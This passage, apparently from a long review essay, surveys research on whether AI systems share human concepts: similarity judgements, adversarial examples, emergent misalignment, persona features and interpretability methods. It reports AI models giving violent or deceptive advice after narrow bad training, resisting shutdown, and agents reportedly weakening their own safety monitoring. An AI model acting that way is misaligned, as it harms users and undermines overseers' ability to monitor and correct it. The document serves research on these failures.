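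### Comparisons with people

Researchers can't read out a person's internal states as they can a network's, so they often use the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. This choice shows which two the participant finds most similar. For a network, researchers find the two pictures that produce the most similar internal states and count the third as the odd one out.

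The largest collection of such judgements, THINGS, has about 4.7 million, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. They came from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Even a perfect model of people in general would match only about two thirds of the choices, because people often disagree.

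*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reported that scaling up networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made them better at classification but did not consistently bring their similarity judgements closer to people's.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) examined where human and machine representations differ. They collected new human judgements, some involving three broadly different things, some involving three things from the same category, and some that required finding the boundary of a category. They tested several image networks before and after further training on human-like judgements.

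| Kind of judgement | Agreement among people | Networks before further training | Networks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Things in the same category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary of a category | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

Some networks could beat the human figure because the researchers scored them against the majority's answer, which an individual person often doesn't give.

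Before the extra training, the networks were weakest on broad comparisons. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the networks picked the cat, because they relied more on background colour and texture. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit for similar reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose Google models that have since been replaced, roughly matched or slightly beat the better image networks but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

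This seems to conflict with Koepke and colleagues, who compared networks with each other and found the most agreement on broad categories. But two networks can arrange broad categories in the same way and still differ from humans, so agreement among networks is weak evidence of agreement with people.

The improvement after training supports the view that people may have to align concepts deliberately. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network to imitate the THINGS judgements, then used it to generate millions of human-like judgements about other pictures, and trained the remaining networks on these. The networks also classified pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 tests that gave them a single labelled example of each category. At least for pictures of familiar things, more human-like similarities don't seem to make networks less useful.

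A network can also make the same choice as people for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used the THINGS judgements and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image network from 2014. It extracted the dimensions that best explained each set of choices, such as how food-related, round or green an object is. There were 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

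Object similarities for people and for the network had a correlation of 0.55. Raters who did not know each dimension's source judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, and more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Even dimensions that looked alike could differ. For example, the human "animal" dimension covered animals consistently, but the network's counterpart missed some animals and also responded strongly to cages and mesh. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions.

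This result is the closest in these studies to the filter-and-chlorine system, which gives the right answers by the wrong criterion. It supports the pessimists' claim that systems can agree with people while relying on different features. It doesn't refute the externalist view that people and machines can share a concept without sharing features, but supporters of that view would still want to know how the network responds to an animal it has missed. VGG-16 is an old network, but four others that the researchers checked had a similar visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

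Models that learn from language look more human in some of these tests. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 about the same 1,854 objects. They extracted 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped the objects much as people do. They describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that language models' representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices less well than agreement among people would allow, and diverged from human representations on dimensions that depend on sight.

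Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) show this pattern across a much wider vocabulary in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words and compared the answers with ratings from several thousand people. The questions covered qualities such as how exciting a word is, how much people experience the thing by smell or touch, and which parts of the body they use to interact with it. They found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other on any of the seven dimensions that don't directly involve the senses or movement. The same was true of four of the six sensory dimensions and two of the five movement dimensions. Models that had also learned from pictures were closer to people on dimensions related to vision.

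This is encouraging for value words to the extent that they depend on how people feel and talk, but less so where they depend on bodies, as Yudkowsky's reflective concepts may. A rating of how exciting a word is also doesn't show how a model would judge an unfamiliar case.

The object studies provide even less evidence about values. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions that underlie people's similarity judgements, including "food-related", "metallic or artificial" and "long or thin". A few, such as "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related", come closer to value concepts. People's similarity judgements also aren't fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that they depend on context and on which of two things people compare with the other.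 A glass of pond water and a glass of tap water may seem alike to someone setting a table and very different to someone who is thirsty.

### Inputs that separate people from machines

All of these comparisons use fairly ordinary pictures and words. Researchers can also search for inputs that people and machines respond to differently, and they found such inputs for image networks long ago.

In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 photographs to make adversarial examples, and a new network was able to learn from the alterations. This result is some of the best evidence for predictive features that humans don't pick out. It also complicates the view that learned representations converge, because different machines can converge on patterns that people don't use.

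People seem to have some sensitivity to the image alterations that mislead neural networks, though far less than networks do. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. More often than chance, people chose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat.

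Training on adversarial examples makes networks more resistant but has not solved the problem. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record of about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures under a standard attack, compared with nearly 100% on unaltered ones. They estimated that people would get about 90% of such pictures right, because some of the alterations change what the picture seems to show. By that estimate, these changes explain part of the gap, but most of it was still a difference between people and machines.

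Metamers reveal the opposite kind of mismatch, in which a network treats two things as the same but people may not. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that look identical but have different physical make-ups. For instance, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same to people as pure yellow light. Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. They started with noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer of the network responded in nearly the same way as it did to a natural image or sound. When they matched a late layer, people often couldn't recognise the result at all.

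Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too. Many of the blind spots were therefore specific to individual networks, rather than evidence of a concept that machines share and humans lack. People could more easily recognise metamers from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but a gap between people and networks remained.

Tests of behaviour are easier to run than tests using metamers, because making metamers requires access to a network's internal states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models. In the 2026 comparison by Xu, Dickens and colleagues, people's mistakes on distorted pictures still resembled other people's mistakes more than any model's. This gives little reason to assume that improved accuracy has removed the difference, though it doesn't show that the newest systems have metamers as strange as those from 2023.

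Average similarity scores can easily miss such cases. If two systems had identical neighbours for 990 of 1,000 inputs and no neighbours in common for the other ten, they would score 0.99. Inputs outside the collection don't affect the score. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures convergence for one input at a time, on the grounds that individual inputs can make systems converge or diverge. This can show which pictures in a collection are unusual, but only if someone thought to include them.

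Metamers are too rare to be expected in a random sample of pictures. Feather and colleagues found theirs by searching for inputs that only had to meet a network's criterion. A system that looks for the cheapest design it can call "clean" does a milder version of the same search. Even if its concept of "clean" closely matched the human one on the designs that engineers usually draw, the two might not match on the designs that such a search finds.

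## Evidence on value concepts in language models

A current language model will almost certainly warn people not to drink water with 200 micrograms of arsenic per litre. This shows that the model can predict what informed people would say, but not whether anything inside it tracks safety, or whether that internal state would affect the model's choices if it ran a water treatment plant. Researchers have plenty of evidence about what models can predict, less about their internal states, and the least about their choices.

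### Knowing and caring

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. Carlsmith argues that it has to learn at this stage what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest". When developers later train the model to behave in particular ways, that training can build on these concepts. By contrast, natural selection couldn't shape human motives to aim directly at spreading genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness.

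The usual reply is that a system can understand what people mean without caring about it, just as the actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's example can predict what drunk people will do without getting drunk. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that a concept is more likely to shape a model's motives if the model has it early. He also points out that fairly simple training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over to somewhat unfamiliar situations. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons people recognise, such as finishing a task. He still finds it quite plausible that their motives would look strange to anyone who fully understood them. According to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents had taken routine instructions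 as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Some evidence suggests that models track value concepts internally. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that recovered broad moral categories from models' middle layers with a simple linear formula. It also cites evidence that models' answers about concrete cases can conflict with the principles they endorse. To find out whether an internal state guides behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what the model does.

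### From bad code to bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

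Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found bad answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the effect spreads. In the most important control, the training requests were for flawed code to use in a security course. The code was nearly the same, but most of the misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the model was responding to what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

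Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. With GPT-4o's help, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any one field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

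Reinforcement learning on a different model also produced the effect. A reward is a number and contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model has already learned. The effect was easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code returned it almost to normal, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned.

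### Features that change behaviour

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They split its internal states into 2.1 million features, using a method explained in the next section, and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They added these features one at a time to the original model's internal states to see which made it misbehave.

The most effective feature, named "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. It clearly influences what the model does, unlike the uncertainty features described earlier, which tracked a model's errors without affecting its accuracy. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the standard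 test still found no misaligned answers at that level.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature could make as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that had this effect, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

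Nadaf looked for the relevant structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal states therefore had to come from the description. These differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the shared part during bad training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

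However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what makes that behaviour spread. More generally, Pierucci and colleagues warn that methods based on human labels are especially good at finding the concepts that models share with people. Wang and colleagues began with unlabelled features, but their search has a similar problem because they kept the ones that affected behaviour people call misaligned. Their results show that some human-like value concepts guide models, but not how much of a model's behaviour depends on them.

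### One distinction or several

A model trained on insecure code can start behaving badly in many other ways. Some people find this effect, called emergent misalignment, reassuring because it suggests that the model has a general distinction between good and bad that covers much the same things as ours. A security flaw has little in common with a bank robbery except that people disapprove of both. If the model had learned good behaviour as a set of unrelated rules, the training could have changed its rule about code and left the others alone. Even Yudkowsky wrote on X in February 2025 that the finding was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

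If there were only one such distinction, different kinds of bad behaviour should rise and fall together. Domingues and colleagues tested this by training eight models on 13 datasets and scoring eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions were a good measure of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor measure of the ways in which it had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one of the eight behaviours.

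Deception was the most common difference. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics answers gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but their average rate of deception rose 31% of the way from its original level to 100%. "Honest" and "harmless" therefore seem to be partly separate for these models, as they are for people. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset and used other language models to judge the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. The two newest models changed least. One hardly changed, possibly because the training method reached too little of its network.

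Researchers have also produced emergent misalignment with data that isn't immoral, by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. If a model's distinction between good and bad were purely moral, training it on musical taste shouldn't affect its conduct. A broader distinction might explain the result, since people call both music and conduct "bad", but the model may also have picked up the character of someone who enjoys being contrary.

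The main rival explanation is that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as test questions become less like the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal states to measure how far each test question was from the training questions. The closer it was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness across 12 experiments. When they changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, rewriting medical advice as code or code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

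Researchers looked for a direction in the models' internal states that separated misaligned answers from good ones. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This is hard to explain if both kinds of training push a model along a single line from good to bad.

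Some of the basic findings are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Nadaf could not reproduce the security-course control with a smaller model. Training on insecure code made 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers misaligned, while training on the same code presented as educational made 4.5–8.0% misaligned.

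Similarity to the training data doesn't explain everything either, because we still need to explain what makes a question about money similar to advice about cars. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal states before it was trained on bad advice partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly. The similarities that matter are therefore ones the model had already learned, largely from human writing.

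It seems most likely that models have several overlapping, humanlike distinctions, such as reckless versus careful and sarcastic versus sincere, and that bad training most affects the distinctions closest to it. This counts against the view that models' values are a jumble of unrelated rules. It is much weaker evidence about where a model would draw the line between safe and unsafe, because recognizing that robbing a bank is bad doesn't require a precise concept of harm.

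### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) puts many of these findings into a general theory. To predict human writing, a model must learn to simulate the people and characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this character. On this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

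Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to the Assistant being conscientious, 1% to it being malicious and 1% to it being incompetent. Then it sees the Assistant slip a security flaw into a program, which a conscientious programmer would do 0.1% of the time, a malicious one 50% and an incompetent one 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of malice rises to 63% and the probability of conscientiousness falls to 12%. If the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a course, all three characters might well have supplied one, and the probabilities would hardly have changed. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' control. The calculation is only an analogy, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which training only updates such probabilities, is probably too strong.

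They also cite findings that models use many of the same internal features for the Assistant as for characters in stories. They add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones formed later, which would bias researchers towards finding evidence for the theory.

They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. They discuss a rival view in which the underlying model is like a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals, which may be inscrutable, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. In between, a model might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, if developers trained it to keep users engaged, it might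 switch characters until one kept the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that goal.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant solving a problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the model before its later training gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected more than the Assistant's own words. But outside conversations, models with this later training usually continue text much as models without it do, which is some evidence against a shoggoth with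 goals of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think either observation settles the matter.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the theory is incomplete. After bad training, models' answers became consistently less evil with distance from the training data. This did not happen when the researchers instructed models to act evil. If bad training had fully switched the models to a villainous character, they should have behaved more like the models told to act evil.

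If the theory is mostly right, the Assistant's concept of "safe" comes from human characters, and researchers can check a model for familiar traits such as resentment or ambition. If the shoggoth view is right, the Assistant might use the word perfectly while something else determines the system's choices. Marks and colleagues say the theory hasn't become noticeably less useful as developers have done more post-training, but they think it could.

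### Judgements on less familiar cases

Language models often match people's average moral judgements on standard scenarios very closely. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this match holds when small changes in wording greatly change the meaning. They reworded 30 scenarios and asked 374 people and four models to rate either version from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

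| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | +3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.2 | −1.6 |

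The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The models seem to have judged the scenarios partly by their resemblance to well-known ones, which would mislead them when an important word changed. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well avoid these particular mistakes. People may have misread some of the sentences too, since on average they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection.

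A good judge should change its verdict when the meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Newer models do fairly well on the second requirement. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that two rewordings that kept the meaning left a model's most common answer unchanged in 50–75% of dilemmas, and hardly affected which dilemmas it judged more or less favourably. But Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that adding irrelevant emotional pictures or stories could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even in clear cases. Irrelevant factors, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, can also influence people's moral judgements.

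Models can also agree with people about a dilemma but respond differently when its details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with dilemmas about breaking a rule, such as smuggling medicine for a stranger. They then spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced the stranger with a relative. Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, and the largest shifts usually came from spelling out the benefits. The 132 people in their survey shifted most when a relative was involved. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50. A much smaller model agreed on only 35% but followed people's shifts better for two of the three kinds of change. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest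 that agreement on the original dilemmas is a poor predictor of agreement on altered ones.

Language models can agree with people's moral judgments but attribute different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it. Five models largely agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the doctor's character. People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was acting more from duty than one who kept quiet but was no keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards colleagues. All five models attributed a stronger wish to help to the doctor who reported it, and most attributed little or no extra hostility. Such a system might judge ordinary whistleblowers as people do but misjudge one motivated by revenge.

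Language models agree with people least where people disagree with each other. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real-life dilemmas. The models reproduced human judgements only when most people agreed, and their explanations drew on a narrower set of values than people's did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Larger models showed people's average preferences in an exaggerated, almost absolute form, and they matched people well in some languages and poorly in others.

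Those differences between languages may have little to do with the societies that speak them. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that models' moral ratings varied across nine languages about as much for stories in which a country's institutions should make no difference as for stories in which they should. So if a model gave different answers in Bengali and English about a well with 30 micrograms of arsenic per litre, that alone would be little reason to think it had learned which standard Bangladesh uses.

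## Finding and translating concepts that people lack

Most of the experiments on language models' values started from distinctions that people already make, such as between careful and reckless advice. Distinctions that nobody has a word for are harder to find. Suppose part of the water-treatment system responds to the compound that no one has measured. An engineer who searched the system's internal states for arsenic and bacteria might find both and still not know that it was tracking anything else.

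### Probes and dictionaries

A network's internal state at one point in its computation is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The simplest tool for reading it is a probe, which is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the numbers in the state. Researchers record the states for inputs they have labelled, such as plants with and without arsenic in the water, and choose weights that make the score high for one group and low for the other. If the score also separates plants they didn't use to choose the weights, the state contains information about arsenic. Researchers can't use this method to find a compound they have never heard of, because they can't label plants by it.

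A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a long dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, and rebuilds each state as a sum of a few of them:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

For any one state, nearly all the strengths a₁ to aₘ are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to bring the sum as close as possible to the original state while keeping the number of nonzero terms small. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" among the 2.1 million features in a dictionary of this kind.

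Human concepts come in at the next step, when a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is most active and tries to name what they have in common. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers commonly judge such methods by whether they can give the results sensible names. By that standard, an entry that fits no familiar theme looks like a defect, although someone looking for alien concepts would want to keep it. A good name can also mislead. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which entries matched recognisable features of the input but had little effect on the model's later computation.

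### Turning internal states into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. Its autoencoder has two halves, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single internal state and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the state. The researchers train both halves at once and reward the verbaliser when the estimate is close to the original.

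They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt states) / (mean squared distance of the states from their average)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers' autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text left 20–40% of the variation unexplained. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an unexplained share of 39% for Claude Opus 4.6.

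A distinction can matter a great deal but account for very little variation. One that applies to one input in a hundred has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, while an equally strong one that divides the inputs in half has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An autoencoder could lose the rare distinction completely and score almost as well as one that kept it.

The descriptions have nevertheless been useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before it switched languages, the descriptions of its internal states suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. That clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

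The researchers also checked some descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model reached the rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the word "rabbit" in the description had captured something the model was using.

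However, many of the statements in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of a passage were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about particular details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than single claims, especially themes that recur from word to word.

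The same robustness test raises a more serious doubt. Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both halves of the autoencoder on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. The test, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, compared normal guesses with deliberately false ones from Claude. After full training, the autoencoder that started from normal guesses explained 70% of the variance. The one that started from false guesses explained 68%, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with normal guesses, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

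One likely reason is that both autoencoders correctly quoted the last word of the passage, which seems to carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess scored 0.67. The result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good translation, although Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the descriptions of Opus 4.6 are far more accurate. Even for Opus 4.6, the 61% of variation that the text explains may include things no human reader would learn from it.

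### Distinctions without names

Some of the variation that the text misses may be noise, and some may be ordinary information that didn't fit into a few paragraphs. In their September 2026 paper, Pierucci and colleagues consider whether some of what goes on inside a model has no human equivalent. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the ones that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the rest, X, xeno-representations. The scheme doesn't cover human concepts that the model lacks.

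They argue that there are far more possible distinctions than describable ones. Any set of internal states counts as a property in their broad sense, because it separates the states inside it from those outside. If there are infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that nobody could number all the sets of states 1, 2, 3 and so on, even with unlimited time. People could number all the descriptions this way, because each is a finite string of symbols, so some properties have no description.

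A real network has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties. In principle someone could describe each property by listing its states, but most of the lists would be impractically long. Even a network of ten on-off units has 1,024 states, so the number of its properties has 309 digits.

This doesn't show that any model uses a distinction that people can't describe, because the number of possible distinctions doesn't indicate which ones a learner will use. A trained network is a finite program, so everything it computes has at least one complete description: its weights and the rules for applying them. That description may be far too long for anyone to understand, but we can't infer from the infinite case how often this happens. Wentworth used a similar count for the word "apple" to argue nearly the opposite, that learners must ignore almost all of the possibilities.

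Their point about existing research is more persuasive. Researchers studying language models keep finding familiar concepts, such as sentiment, refusal and truthfulness. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle, usually attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrials. They answer that researchers have mostly looked for familiar concepts. Probes need labels, and several other methods start from a trait that someone has already put into words. The lack of reported xeno-representations is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. But it isn't evidence that they exist, and language models learn mostly from human writing, which should give them many human concepts.

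Pierucci and colleagues would first look for structures in the model and ask what they mean later. A candidate structure must appear reliably across a defined range of contexts. Changing it must affect what the model computes or does, and researchers should compare this effect with that of changing a random direction. Attempts to interpret the structure must give weak or conflicting answers, while the structure remains stable. They would also confirm each candidate on fresh data, because searching enough structures and outcomes will produce some striking links by chance.

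People's failure to name a candidate concept is only weak evidence that nobody could name it, and the paper acknowledges that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning. One imagined representation responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" roughly covers these cases, and someone who studied enough of them might learn the narrower pattern. All of the paper's examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical, so it proposes a way to search for them but doesn't report finding any.

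### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A system that never learned from people is a more promising place to look for concepts they lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

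Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers assumed that some concept made the chosen line better than the rejected ones, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal states that reflected it. At each step t, they required

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ is the internal state on the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the state on a rejected line, and the dot stands for a weighted sum like a probe's. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality. Of the directions that met the conditions, they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They used AlphaZero's choices instead of human labels.

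To avoid simple ideas, the researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting directions still represented well-known ideas or applied to a single position. To remove these, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that rarely picked the same move as the final version in the relevant positions. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

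They then tested for novelty, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's states in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

Three of the four grandmasters were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

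| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, where a correct answer was one that matched AlphaZero's move. This is encouraging, but the fourth player's gain was one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

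In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king. In one line, this allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move clever, solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

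Chess players have long known how to provoke a pawn and how to sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. So people who already knew almost everything else about the game could learn the new ideas. The researchers also favoured ideas of this sort by dropping any that the weaker network couldn't learn. People can therefore learn at least some new concepts from a machine, but we can't tell from this experiment how many others they would fail to learn.

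Chess is also a favourable case because AlphaZero and the grandmasters both play to win, and anyone can test a plan by playing it out.

### New words for machine concepts

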